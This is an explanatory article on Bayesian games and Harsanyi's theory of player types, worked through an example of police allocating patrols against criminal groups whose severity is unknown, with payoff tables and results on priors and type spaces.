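# Bayesian games against an attacker of unknown type: Harsanyi's framework in the allocation of defensive resources

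## The defender's problem and the terms it needs

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of a contest in which at least one side lacks some important fact about the other, usually what the other side wants, and works with probabilities instead. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist at Berkeley, set out the theory in three papers in 1967 and 1968, and shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this and other work. Security researchers later applied the theory to the problem of a defender, the side that allocates protective resources, with more places to protect than guards to send. An attacker chooses where or how hard to strike, and the defender must decide which places to protect, and how often, without knowing what type of attacker it faces.

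Agencies have used models of this kind to schedule patrols, including at Los Angeles International Airport and in the US Coast Guard. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, rank them among the most successful real-world applications of game theory, though these researchers work on the models themselves.

### Too few patrols and an opponent who adapts

The Indian city of Nagpur has 37 police stations and posts for 9,066 personnel, but only about 8,500 people are serving, according to Fartode (2026), in *Staff shortage, weak ground-level strategy challenge Nagpur Police*. Those people also investigate cases, attend court and keep order at public events, which leaves less time for patrols. Lithuania's police are short of about 1,500 officers, or 22 to 23 percent of all officer posts, as Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian law enforcement services face thousands of vacancies*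 (2026) reports. Filling every vacancy would help, but no force can watch every street at every hour. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that attackers can therefore study the patrols and strike where they are weak.

The best test in the policing literature of whether offenders really do this comes from a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) had police chiefs rank the three best spots in their area for catching drunk drivers. They then randomly assigned police stations either to hold every checkpoint at the top spot or to rotate among all three. Other stations ran no crackdown. Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The number of drunk drivers caught per night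 held steady under rotation and fell over time at the fixed sites, as one would expect if drivers learned where the police stood and took another road.

These were individual drivers, not an organized group watching for police, and the police records did not show which accidents involved drink. Other studies are less clear about displacement. Banerjee and colleagues cite an experiment in Bogotá in which extra patrols seemed to push property crime into other streets but moved violent crime very little. If that pattern is real, the response to a patrol depends on the kind of offender, which a police force may not know.

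Organised groups probably adapt at least as well as motorists do. In *Understanding Police Force Resource Allocation using Adversarial Optimal Transport with Incomplete Information*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2024) model a police dispatcher facing criminals who methodically investigate the patrol plan and then work to undermine it. The dispatcher does not know whether the criminals in a given district commit minor or major crimes.

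Past experience of such groups goes out of date quickly. Europol, the EU's police agency, listed 821 especially threatening criminal networks in 2024. By its 2026 report, only 198 of them remained on the list and 533 new ones had appeared, according to HSToday's *How the EU's Most Threatening Criminal Networks Exploit Society, Europol Report Reveals*. Nearly three quarters of the current list was therefore new. Some of that turnover reflects successful policing and some reflects only restructuring or a changed threat assessment, but either way the police often face a group without a long record.

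### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory describes a contest by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, whether or not money is involved. Hu and colleagues, following the economist Gary Becker, define a criminal group's payoff as its gains from crime, financial or social, minus the punishment it expects. Only comparisons within one player's payoffs matter. Doubling all of the group's payoffs would change none of its choices, and a payoff of 3 for the group does not mean it values an outcome more than the police value one with a payoff of 2.

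A pure strategy is one definite choice. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) follows the security literature in defining a defender's pure strategy as a specific allocation of resources across targets. A target is any place or asset, such as a district, that the defender can protect and the attacker can strike. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) introduces the idea with matching pennies, a game in which two people each show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so it is sensible to choose at random.

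Police who send a patrol car to the same district every night are predictable players. If they choose the district at random instead, each district has a coverage, which here means the probability that the car is there on a given night. Theorists disagree about whether people in general really randomise or whether the probabilities only describe their opponents' uncertainty. For patrols, it works well enough to treat the randomising as real. In Rajasthan, the research team drew up each station's random rotation in advance, and the police drove to the places on the list.

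A player's best response is the action that serves them best given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Some games have an equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, two people who want to meet and don't care where can settle on any one place, and neither has a reason to go elsewhere if the other goes there.

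In a patrol game with one car and two tempting districts, any equilibrium usually has to involve chance. If the police always keep the car in district 1, the group goes to district 2. The police then want the car in district 2, the group goes back to district 1, and the cycle repeats.

Game theorists usually assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge, so that each side can reason about the other in this way. This is a stronger condition than mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows, so the fact is only mutual knowledge. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without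 end.

A criminal group's payoffs in a patrol game are common knowledge if the police know what the group wants, the group knows that they know, and so on indefinitely. The group has little reason to announce what it wants.

### Not knowing the opponent and not seeing its moves

Harsanyi separated two gaps in knowledge that are easy to confuse. In a footnote near the start of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), he reserved "incomplete information" for ignorance of the rules of the game, including the payoffs and the actions available. "Imperfect information" is ignorance of moves that players, or chance, have already made.

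Bridge is a game of complete but imperfect information. Everyone at the table knows the rules, the scoring and what the others are trying to do, but nobody sees all the cards. Police are in the same situation if they know exactly what a gang is after but not which district it has picked tonight. If they also don't know what the gang is after, their information is incomplete as well. A camera on every corner would show them where the gang is, but they would still have to guess where it would go if they moved a patrol car.

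By the mid-1960s theorists had written a good deal about games with imperfect information, but Harsanyi complained that they had almost entirely neglected games with incomplete information, even though people in economic, political and military conflicts often face them. His main example was two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources.

Harsanyi identified three main ways in which information can be incomplete. Players may not know what physical result their actions will produce, how much someone values a given result, or which actions someone has available. He showed that all three can be written as uncertainty about payoffs. For example, the police may not know whether a group has the vehicles to reach district 2, and so whether striking there is an available action. They can model every group as able to strike there, but assign a group without vehicles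 such a low payoff for trying that it never does. The group's behaviour is unchanged, and the police are now uncertain only about payoffs. "Not knowing the opponent's payoffs" can therefore serve as shorthand for all three kinds of ignorance.

Harsanyi grouped the missing facts about a player into the player's "type". An attacker's type, written θ, is everything relevant that the attacker knows about itself and the defender does not. Harsanyi's method treats the type as the result of a lottery whose odds the players know.

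### One patrol, two districts

A small example shows what depends on the attacker's type. The police have one patrol, which on any night covers district 1 with probability x and district 2 with probability 1 − x. One criminal group strikes one district. The group is one of two types, "minor" or "major", which differ in severity, meaning how much harm the group's crimes do.

| | Minor group | Major group |
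|---|---|---|
| Group's payoff from an unpoliced strike in district 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group's payoff from an unpoliced strike in district 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Police loss from an unpoliced strike in either district | 1 | 4 |
| Payoff to both sides from a policed strike | 0 | 0 |
| Prior probability of the type | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The prior, written μ, is the probability of each type before anyone observes anything. The simplest case to solve does not use the prior, because the police already know the type.

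Suppose also that the police move first, choosing x and keeping to it. The group learns x, perhaps by watching for some weeks, but not where the car will be tonight. It then strikes wherever its expected payoff is higher.

If the attacker is a minor group, a strike on district 1 is worth 3(1 − x) to it on average, because the district is unpoliced with probability 1 − x. District 2 is unpoliced with probability x, and a strike there is worth x on average. The two are equal when 3(1 − x) = x, which gives x = 3/4. Below this level, the group prefers district 1, and the police lose 1 − x on average, which shrinks as x rises. Above it, the group switches to district 2, where the car seldom goes, and the expected loss jumps to more than 3/4. The best defence is therefore x = 3/4, the highest coverage of district 1 that does not drive the group to district 2, with an expected loss of 1/4.

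At x = 3/4 the group is indifferent, and the expected loss of 1/4 assumes that it then chooses district 1, as the police would like. This assumption matters little, because at x = 0.74 the group strictly prefers district 1, by 0.78 to 0.74, and the expected loss is only slightly higher, at 0.26.

Perhaps surprisingly, the police do best when the group keeps striking the district they guard most heavily. The shopping street is so attractive to a minor group that patrols on three nights out of four do not deter it, and most of its attempts there run into the patrol.

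To a major group, a strike in district 1 is worth 1 − x and a strike in district 2 is worth 2x, so the group is indifferent between them at x = 1/3. If coverage of district 1 is lower, the group strikes there and the police lose 4(1 − x), which is more than 8/3. If it is higher, the group strikes district 2 and the police lose 4x. Assuming again that an indifferent group does what suits the police, which here means striking district 2, the best defence is x = 1/3. The patrol now spends two nights in three at the warehouses, and the expected loss is 4/3.

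So the best defence depends on the group's type, which the police have not observed. They should favour district 1 against a minor group and district 2 against a major one, and planning for the wrong type increases their loss in either case. If they set x = 3/4 and the group is major, it attacks district 2, which is unguarded three nights in four, and they lose 3 instead of 4/3. If they set x = 1/3 and the group is minor, it attacks district 1 and they lose 2/3 instead of 1/4.

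Theorists have given four main answers to what the police should do then. In the first, neither side sees the other's choice, and the police look for a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which is a defence and a plan for each type of group such that neither the police nor any type gains by changing its choice alone. Hu and colleagues take this approach to police dispatch. In the second, the police commit to a defence that every type can observe before it responds. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues set out to solve this game in *Playing games for security*. In the third, the police plan without assuming that the group shares their prior, and in some versions without any prior at all. In the fourth, the police face the group repeatedly and learn about it from its past attacks. Kar, Fang and colleagues compare models of attacker behaviour for this setting in *A Game of Thrones*.

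## How Harsanyi turned an unknown opponent into a solvable game

### An endless chain of guesses

Police who do not know what a criminal group wants can start with a guess, such as a 60 percent chance that the group is minor. If neither side sees the other's choice in advance, the police need more than that guess to plan a patrol. The group will strike where it expects no patrol, and that expectation depends on what it thinks the police believe about it. So the police also need to estimate what the group thinks their guess is. The group can reason in the same way, so the police then need to estimate what the group thinks about that estimate, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point.

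Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made almost no progress. He called a player's belief about the opponent's payoffs a first-order expectation, a belief about the opponent's first-order expectation a second-order expectation, and so on. The players in his theory are "Bayesian", meaning they assign a probability to everything they don't know and choose whatever gives them the highest payoff on average. A first-order expectation is then a probability distribution over possible payoffs, and a second-order expectation is a probability distribution over those distributions. With n players, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. Robert Aumann had shown how to define distributions over distributions rigorously, but Harsanyi still expected any model built from them to be "extremely complicated and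 cumbersome".

Harsanyi's own method replaces the game with one whose rules everybody knows and in which only the result of a lottery is hidden at the start. He first presented it at a Princeton conference in April 1965 and revised it after a workshop in Jerusalem that autumn with Aumann, Michael Maschler and the German economist Reinhard Selten.

Arms control was an early use of Harsanyi's framework. According to Encyclopedia.com's biography, *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he and other game theorists advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968 through Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm, and his work on incomplete information helped provide the project's theoretical basis. *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, by Mertens and Zamir, cites Aumann and Maschler's survey of repeated games with incomplete information, which appeared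 in Mathematica's 1967 report on gradual disarmament.

### Writing every kind of ignorance as ignorance of payoffs

Harsanyi began by converting every kind of ignorance into uncertainty about payoffs. He pointed out that the difference between not knowing what an action will do and not knowing whether the opponent can take it depends partly on how the action is described. Suppose an army does not know how many firearms the enemy has. If a "strategy" means firing a given percentage of the guns, the army knows which strategies the enemy has but not how much destruction each would cause. If it means firing a given number of guns, the army can predict the destruction but does not know whether the enemy has that many.

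The same method handles uncertainty about what the opponent *knows*. Suppose the police suspect that a group has a lookout who can see where the patrol car is. Only a group with a lookout can follow the rule "strike district 1 if the car is in district 2, and otherwise strike district 2". The police are therefore unsure whether the group can use this strategy, and the analyst can convert that uncertainty into uncertainty about payoffs, as with the group that might lack vehicles.

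### What a type contains

Harsanyi then divided the unknown quantities into those that no player knows and those that only some players know. An example of the first kind is whether heavy rain will keep people off the shopping street tonight. Each player averages over such quantities using their own probabilities, which removes them from the problem and leaves only the second kind.

For each player i, the list a_i holds what that player alone knows about the payoffs, and the list b_i describes the player's own beliefs, so far as the others are unsure of them. Put together, they form the player's attribute vector:

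c_i = (a_i, b_i)

Harsanyi also called it the information vector, because it contains everything the player knows beyond what all players know. A type is one value of this vector, and θ denotes the attacker's type.

In the game with one patrol and two districts, the group's a-part has a single entry, "minor" or "major". Its b-part is empty because the police have no secrets, and the group knows that they assign probability 0.6 to its being minor. If the group thought that the police might instead assign 0.3, the police would also have two types, with the same payoffs but different b-parts.

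The set of values that c_i can take is its range space, C_i. Harsanyi defined it as the Cartesian product A_i × B_i, the set of all pairs of one possible a_i and one possible b_i. Two levels of severity and three possible beliefs would give six types. A_i can itself be a product, for instance of the severities of crime in several districts. The Cartesian product of all the players' range spaces contains every combination of types that could occur in the game.

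Harsanyi called the full description of the game its standard form. It lists each player's strategies, range space and payoff function, and a rule, R_i, for the player's beliefs. The rule gives the probability that player i assigns to each combination of the other players' types, given player i's own type. The game still has incomplete information at this point, and each player's beliefs are specified separately.

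### One table of odds

Harsanyi's key step was to look for a single lottery that could have produced every player's beliefs. He called the lottery's odds the basic probability distribution, written R*. R* gives the probability of every combination of types, and all the players know it. Each player learns only their own type and uses R* to calculate the probabilities of the others' types.

A variation on the two-district game shows how much information one table can hold. Suppose the police have an informer who sometimes reports that a group is major, and is sometimes wrong. The group does not know whether the police have received a report.

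| | Report | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Major group | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The police know which column they are in, and the group knows its row. Police with a report assign a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 3/4, to the group being major, while police without one assign 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. A minor group thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the police have a report, and a major group thinks the chance is 3/4.

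The same table gives the higher-order expectations. A major group's second-order expectation is a 3/4 chance that the police have a report and are 3/4 sure the group is major, and a 1/4 chance that they have no report and are only 1/6 sure. Police with a report can go one level further. They put 3/4 on the group being major and therefore expecting a report with probability 3/4, and 1/4 on its being minor and expecting one with probability 1/6. Further levels require no new numbers in the table. Harsanyi got rid of the regress by letting the table determine the expectations at every level, so nobody has to write them down.

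Harsanyi called the original game and the lottery game "Bayes-equivalent" if they meet three conditions. They must have the same strategies and range spaces, and the same payoff functions. Each player's beliefs in the original game must also equal the conditional probabilities that R* gives:

R_i(other players' types | c_i) = R*(other players' types | c_i)

Harsanyi then postulated that a player should treat two Bayes-equivalent games in the same way, because a Bayesian makes the same choice with a personal probability of 0.6 as with a known long-run frequency of 0.6.

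The equivalence holds for the player whose view of the game the analyst has written down. If the police draw up the table, they can use it to work out how to act on their beliefs. But the group may have a different table in mind, and then the police's table may not predict what the group will do.

The lottery game has complete but imperfect information, and theorists already knew how to analyse games of that kind. No lottery need ever have taken place. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, lecture slides for a course at Bocconi University, notes that the same mathematics can represent either a real chance event that only some players have seen or a lack of information about the opponent, and warns that the two differ in important ways. For police, one difference is that they can check real odds against a record. If 600 of the last 1,000 groups in a city turned out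 to be minor, 0.6 is an estimate of the share of groups there that are minor, whereas for a single new group with no obvious predecessors, a probability of 0.6 is a judgement.

### Random vector, prior lottery, posterior lottery

Harsanyi gave three descriptions of what the lottery does, and considered them essentially equivalent.

In the random-vector model, there is one police force and one group, and chance gives the group its type after the game has begun. Harsanyi normally meant this version when he wrote of a "Bayesian game". It oddly implies that the group exists, however briefly, without knowing whether its own crimes are minor or major.

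In the prior-lottery model, chance picks the group that the police will face from a population of minor and major groups. Harsanyi thought this model best described how such situations arise. It shows the situation as seen by an outside observer who has all the information the players share but none of their private information. A crime analyst with good statistics on the city's groups, but no file on the one the police face, would be close to that position. Strictly speaking, though, the model is not a game, because the formal definition requires the players' identities to be settled before any move, including a move by chance.

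Selten proposed the posterior-lottery model, in which the minor group and the major group are separate players and both choose a district. Chance then makes one of them active, and the other gets a payoff of zero whatever it chose. The number of players is the total number of types on all sides, so the two-district game has three players, and the version with the informer has four. The model has the advantage that every player knows its own type from the start, though its drawback is that only one player in each role is real.

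Treating the types as players also scales their payoffs. The minor group is active only 60 percent of the time, so its expected payoffs are 0.6 times what they would otherwise be. This doesn't change its choices, because the payoffs of all its options shrink by the same factor.

Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, used Selten's version to show that such a game has the same equilibria as a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate contests with each of the others. In the two-district game, the police in effect play one contest against the minor group, with weight 0.6, and another against the major group, with weight 0.4. The two groups have no contest with each other. Existing methods for solving polymatrix games therefore worked for Bayesian games as well.

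### The normal form and its size

The other route is to keep one group as a single player and let it choose a plan, a rule that sets its action for each type it might be. Harsanyi called such a rule a normalized strategy. The normal form of the game lists every plan and the average payoffs it leads to.

With two districts and two types, the group has four pure plans. In each cell of the last two columns below, the first number is the police's expected loss and the second is the group's expected payoff, averaged over the types using the prior of 0.6 and 0.4.

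| If minor, strike | If major, strike | Patrol in district 1 | Patrol in district 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | District 1 | 0, 0 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| District 1 | District 2 | 1.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 1.8 |
| District 2 | District 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.6, 0.4 |
| District 2 | District 2 | 2.2, 1.4 | 0, 0 |

For example, if the patrol is in district 2 and the plan is for both types to strike district 1, the police lose 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. The group's payoff is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, which also happens to be 2.2.

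We can average the payoffs of a minor group with those of a major one, even though no group is ever both, because changing what one type does affects only that type's part of the average. The plan with the highest average is therefore also the best plan for each type taken separately. For example, if the patrol is certain to be in district 1, the best plan sends both types to district 2, where each would have gone anyway. Harsanyi proved that this holds in general, except perhaps for types that have no chance of occurring.

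The normal form becomes very large as the number of types grows. An attacker with A actions and K types has A^K pure plans, because each plan chooses one action for every type. With three targets, eight types give 3⁸ = 6,561 plans, nine give 19,683, and 20 give about 3.5 billion. Selten's version treats the eight types as eight players with three actions each, so there are only 24 actions to list. Any combination of the eight players' choices is still a plan, but a computer no longer has to write out each one as a separate row.

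### Equilibrium in the converted game

Once the original game has become a lottery game, the players still need a way to choose their strategies. Harsanyi's second paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), showed that the Nash equilibria of the lottery game are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the original game. Theorists now usually call a Bayesian equilibrium a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

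This let theorists use everything they had already proved about Nash equilibrium. The most useful result was John Nash's own theorem that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that the players may use mixed strategies. Nash had proved it by page 6 of his 27-page thesis, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a seminar for the Nobel prize that Nash, Harsanyi and Selten shared. A patrol game with a finite number of districts and types becomes a finite lottery game, so it must have a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. There may be more than one, and finding even one may be hard.

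In a 1973 paper, Harsanyi used types to explain why players might seem to randomise in equilibrium without actually doing so. According to *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he supposed that each player's payoffs are subject to small disturbances known only to that player. A group might have a driver who is ill tonight, or have heard that a certain shop has just been restocked. Each type then makes one definite choice, but the police do not know about the driver or the shop, so the choice looks random to them. As the disturbances shrink towards zero, the behaviour the police see approaches the mixed strategy of the undisturbed game.

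In Part II, Harsanyi also warned about the normal form. A real group already knows its type when it chooses a target, but in the normal form it chooses a plan for every type it might be before learning which one it is. Harsanyi called the first delayed commitment and the second immediate commitment. The difference doesn't affect a player choosing alone, for the reason given above, but it can matter a great deal when players bargain. Two people who don't yet know their own types could agree that one of them will give way in some cases in return for a gain in others. Once they know which case they are in, the one who has to give way has no reason to agree. Harsanyi therefore recommended a "semi-normal" form, which keeps the plans but lists the payoffs of each type separately. Police and criminal groups don't usually negotiate over patrols, so the ordinary normal form is mostly safe here.

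### Beliefs that fit one lottery and beliefs that don't

All of this assumes that a basic probability distribution exists. One always exists in the simple two-district game because the police have only one type, so whatever probabilities they give to "minor" and "major" can serve as the odds of the lottery. When both sides have private information, there may be no single distribution consistent with both sides' beliefs.

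In the informer example, suppose the police still put the probability of "major" at 3/4 with a report and 1/6 without one, but both types of group put the chance of a report at 1/10. In any single table where minor and major groups are equally likely to cause a report, a report carries no information about severity, so the police would hold the same belief with or without one. Because their beliefs differ, no table can produce both sides' beliefs, and no lottery game is Bayes-equivalent to this one. Such a case could arise if the police know that their informer is well placed, while the group thinks that the informer knows nothing and reports at random.

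Harsanyi called a game consistent if one basic probability distribution can yield every player's beliefs as conditional probabilities, and inconsistent otherwise. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he proved that in a consistent game this distribution is essentially unique. If an analyst finds two that fit, it makes no difference which one they use.

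He also argued for using a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to. He reasoned that people's beliefs differ because their information differs, so before the lottery, when nobody has private information, they should all hold the same prior. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, and many reject it. Harsanyi himself extended the theory to inconsistent games. Selten's model is convenient for these games because each type in it is a player with its own beliefs, which need not come from a common source.

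### Whether a type can hold every level of belief

Harsanyi's shortcut of replacing the regress with types might exclude some opponents. The major group in the informer example has expectations at every level, but they are simple enough to come from a table with four cells. A real group might have stranger beliefs about what the police believe about its beliefs, and so on, that no such table could produce.

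Mertens and Zamir answered this in 1985 by building the hierarchy of beliefs that Harsanyi had avoided. They started with the possible payoffs, added every possible belief about the payoffs, then every possible belief about the payoffs and the opponent's beliefs, and so on without end. Each level must agree with the one below it, so a player who gives "minor" a probability of 0.6 at the first level cannot give it 0.7 at the second.

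They found that a complete, infinite list of beliefs that fit together in this way determines one probability distribution over the payoffs and the opponent's complete lists, so no further level of beliefs is needed. Each list can therefore serve as a type in Harsanyi's sense without losing any of the beliefs in the hierarchy. The set of all such lists is a type space containing every coherent hierarchy. Zamir (2008) calls it the universal belief space in *Bayesian Games*, and many economists call it the universal type space. It also contains beliefs that no single lottery could produce, so its existence does not settle whether players ought to share a prior.

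The universal space is too big to compute with. Mertens and Zamir also proved that a game with a finite number of possible states can approximate any game of this kind, which gives some support to an analyst who can include only eight types. But the finite game approximates the players' beliefs, and a small difference in beliefs can lead to a large difference in actions.

The best-known example is Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Two players each choose action A or action B. They do best if both choose A in the more likely of two situations and both choose B in the other. A player who chooses B alone always loses more than a success would bring, while choosing A carries no risk of loss. Only one player learns which situation they are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls this player Lizzi and the other Joanna, and gives the situation that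 favours A a probability of 0.51.

If the situation favours B, Lizzi's computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. If each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, the computers send 100 messages on average before they stop. Each message that arrives adds another level of "I know that you know". Intuitively, the players can safely choose B after 50 or so of these levels.

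Lizzi and Joanna both choose A, however many messages get through. When the situation favours A, Lizzi's computer sends nothing and she chooses A. If Joanna receives nothing, it is more than 99 percent likely that nothing was sent, so she also chooses A. Now suppose that Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message was lost, which has a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, so the chance that Joanna has heard nothing and will choose A is just over 50 percent, which is enough to make A the better choice for Lizzi. Joanna reasons in the same way if her first reply goes unanswered, and the argument repeats for every number of messages. If it were common knowledge that the situation favoured B, however, both choosing B would be an equilibrium.

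Rubinstein's players want to act together and fear acting alone, as two police forces planning a joint raid would. The interests of police and a gang mostly conflict, so the example is not evidence that patrol plans are equally fragile. But it does show that an analyst cannot assume that beliefs above some high level of the hierarchy don't matter. A model in which the police have a prior and the gang knows it usually also takes that prior to be common knowledge, which is an assumption about every higher level too.

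## Building an attacker's type from sub-types

### What belongs in a type

Harsanyi's definition of a type is broad. A criminal group's type could include its aims, the value it places on each target, its budget, its skill and the severity of its crimes. An analyst who tried to include everything would never finish the model, so much of the work is deciding what to leave out.

Researchers often leave only one or two features of a game uncertain. Some use Colonel Blotto games, in which two players simultaneously divide limited forces among several battlefields. According to *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games* (2020), Adamo and Matros studied a version in which players do not know each other's budgets, and Kovenock and Roberson studied one in which players are unsure what the battlefields are worth. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with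 Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume the defender does not know how many targets an attacker will strike at once, which they call its attack intensity. A hacker who has taken over more computers can attack more servers, and poachers can set more snares in some seasons than in others.

A component belongs in the type if learning it could change the best defence. It might affect where the group strikes or how much harm a strike does. A preference for the shopping street over the warehouses, for example, matters to the police only because it determines where the group strikes. If two components always go together, say because every group that commits major crimes also owns vehicles, the model needs only one of them.

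The police also need a basis for the probabilities. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, split a type into a part for which the planner has a prior and a part for which the planner knows only the possibilities. In their example, a firm has records of how often each division needs money, but not of how the manager weighs one division against another. Police may likewise have good records of severity in each district but no idea how a new group ranks the districts. A made-up prior for the ranking would hide this gap in their knowledge. Planning without one belongs to the third of the four views.

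### Eight types from three districts

Suppose that the only unknown is severity, but that it can differ from place to place. A group might have a contact inside a bank in one district and nothing better than shoplifting in the next. The sub-type θ_q is the severity of the group's crimes in district q, and its possible values form the set Θ_q = {minor, major}. With three districts, the type space is the Cartesian product

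Θ = Θ_1 × Θ_2 × Θ_3

which contains every way of picking one value for each district. Hu and colleagues build their criminals' types like this. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types, and the table lists them with two possible priors.

| Type | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Independent prior | Correlated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minor | minor | minor | 0.216 | 0.48 |
| 2 | major | minor | minor | 0.144 | 0.04 |
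| 3 | minor | major | minor | 0.144 | 0.04 |
| 4 | minor | minor | major | 0.144 | 0.04 |
| 5 | major | major | minor | 0.096 | 0.04 |
| 6 | major | minor | major | 0.096 | 0.04 |
| 7 | minor | major | major | 0.096 | 0.04 |
| 8 | major | major | major | 0.064 | 0.28 |

Each new district doubles the number of types, so twenty districts give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 types. A third level of severity would increase the eight types to 27, while adding a budget that is either large or small would instead increase them to 16. A product can also include combinations that make no sense, such as a group with no money that strikes everywhere at once. The analyst can leave these in with a probability of zero.

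### Joint and independent priors

The marginal probability of "major" in district 1 is the sum of the probabilities of all the types that are major there, which are types 2, 5, 6 and 8. That sum is 0.4 under either prior, and the same is true of the other two districts. An analyst who looked at one district at a time could not tell the priors apart.

If the sub-types are independent, the police can compute the whole table from those three marginals. The probability of a type is the product of the probabilities of its sub-types, so type 5 has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. Without independence, the police need seven numbers, because the eight probabilities sum to 1. For twenty districts, they need 20 numbers with independence and 1,048,575 without it, and no police force has the records to estimate a million probabilities.

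Independence is a strong assumption about criminals, though, because it means that learning what a group does in district 1 would not change anyone's estimate for district 2. That could be reasonable for unconnected local gangs, but it is less so for one organisation that moves the same weapons, money and people around a city. Under the correlated prior, if district 1 is major, the chance that district 2 is major too is (0.04 + 0.28)/0.4 = 0.8. If district 1 is minor, it is (0.04 + 0.04)/0.6, or about 0.13. Correlation can also be negative. For example, a group with only one skilled crew might be able to commit major crimes in either district but not in both.

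Hu and colleagues assume that severities are independent, even though their adversary is a single organiser who directs criminals across many neighbourhoods and so seems likely to produce correlated severities. In their model of a single night, however, the assumption does not lower the police's expected payoff.

### When the marginals are enough

Suppose that the police's total loss is the sum of their losses in each district, and that what the group does in a district depends only on its sub-type there. Write ℓ_q(θ_q) for the expected loss in district q, given the patrols and the group's behaviour. The expected total loss is then

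Σ_θ μ(θ) × [ℓ_1(θ_1) + ℓ_2(θ_2) + ℓ_3(θ_3)]

Consider only the district 1 part of this sum. Four of the eight types are major there, and all four contribute the same ℓ_1(major), so we can add up their probabilities first. The total is the marginal probability μ_1(major). The other four give μ_1(minor) in the same way, and the argument works for every district. The whole expression therefore becomes

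Σ_q [μ_q(minor) × ℓ_q(minor) + μ_q(major) × ℓ_q(major)]

The joint probabilities no longer appear, and the derivation did not assume independence. With 20 districts, the police can work with 20 marginal probabilities instead of the million types.

The two priors in the table illustrate this. Suppose that the group strikes all three districts every night, that the police lose 1 from a minor strike in an unpoliced district and 4 from a major one, and that the only patrol is in district 1. The expected loss in each unpoliced district is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, so the total for the two is 4.4. Calculating the expected loss type by type also gives 4.4 under both the independent and the correlated prior.

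The average losses don't show how likely the worst nights are. The chance that districts 2 and 3 are both major, and the police lose 8, is 0.16 under the independent prior and 0.32 under the correlated one. A police chief who would accept a somewhat higher average loss to avoid such nights needs the joint table.

The group's behaviour must also separate by district. It does if the group's payoffs add up over districts and acting in one district doesn't limit what it can do in the others. Its best action in district 1 then depends only on the patrols and its sub-type in that district.

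A similar simplification applies to the players' *actions*. In *Additive Security Games*, Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) study contests in which several guards protect targets and an attacker strikes several targets at once. If payoffs add up over the targets struck, the expected outcome depends only on how likely each side is to choose each target. The police can therefore ignore which pairs of districts their cars cover on the same night, as long as each district is covered with the right probability.

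Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, proves a stronger result for a seller who knows how much buyers tend to value each of several goods but not how those values are correlated. Pricing each good separately earns the same average profit under every possible correlation, and no other scheme, including any kind of bundle, guarantees more.

Police who are unsure about correlation cannot rely on Carroll's reasoning to justify planning each district separately. Carroll's seller can set the price of one good without using up anything needed for another, whereas a patrol car sent to district 1 is unavailable to district 2. The seller also receives payments from the buyer, and the police have no equivalent. Zhang and Zhou give an example in which, without payments, separate treatment is no longer the best protection against unknown correlation.

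### A group that compares districts

The simplification fails if the group has to choose between districts, as it does in the original game with one patrol and two districts. Chen and colleagues' attackers also choose between targets. An attacker able to strike l targets ranks them all by expected payoff and strikes the top l. Payoffs are still summed across districts, but whether the group strikes district 1 now depends on the payoff it could expect in district 2.

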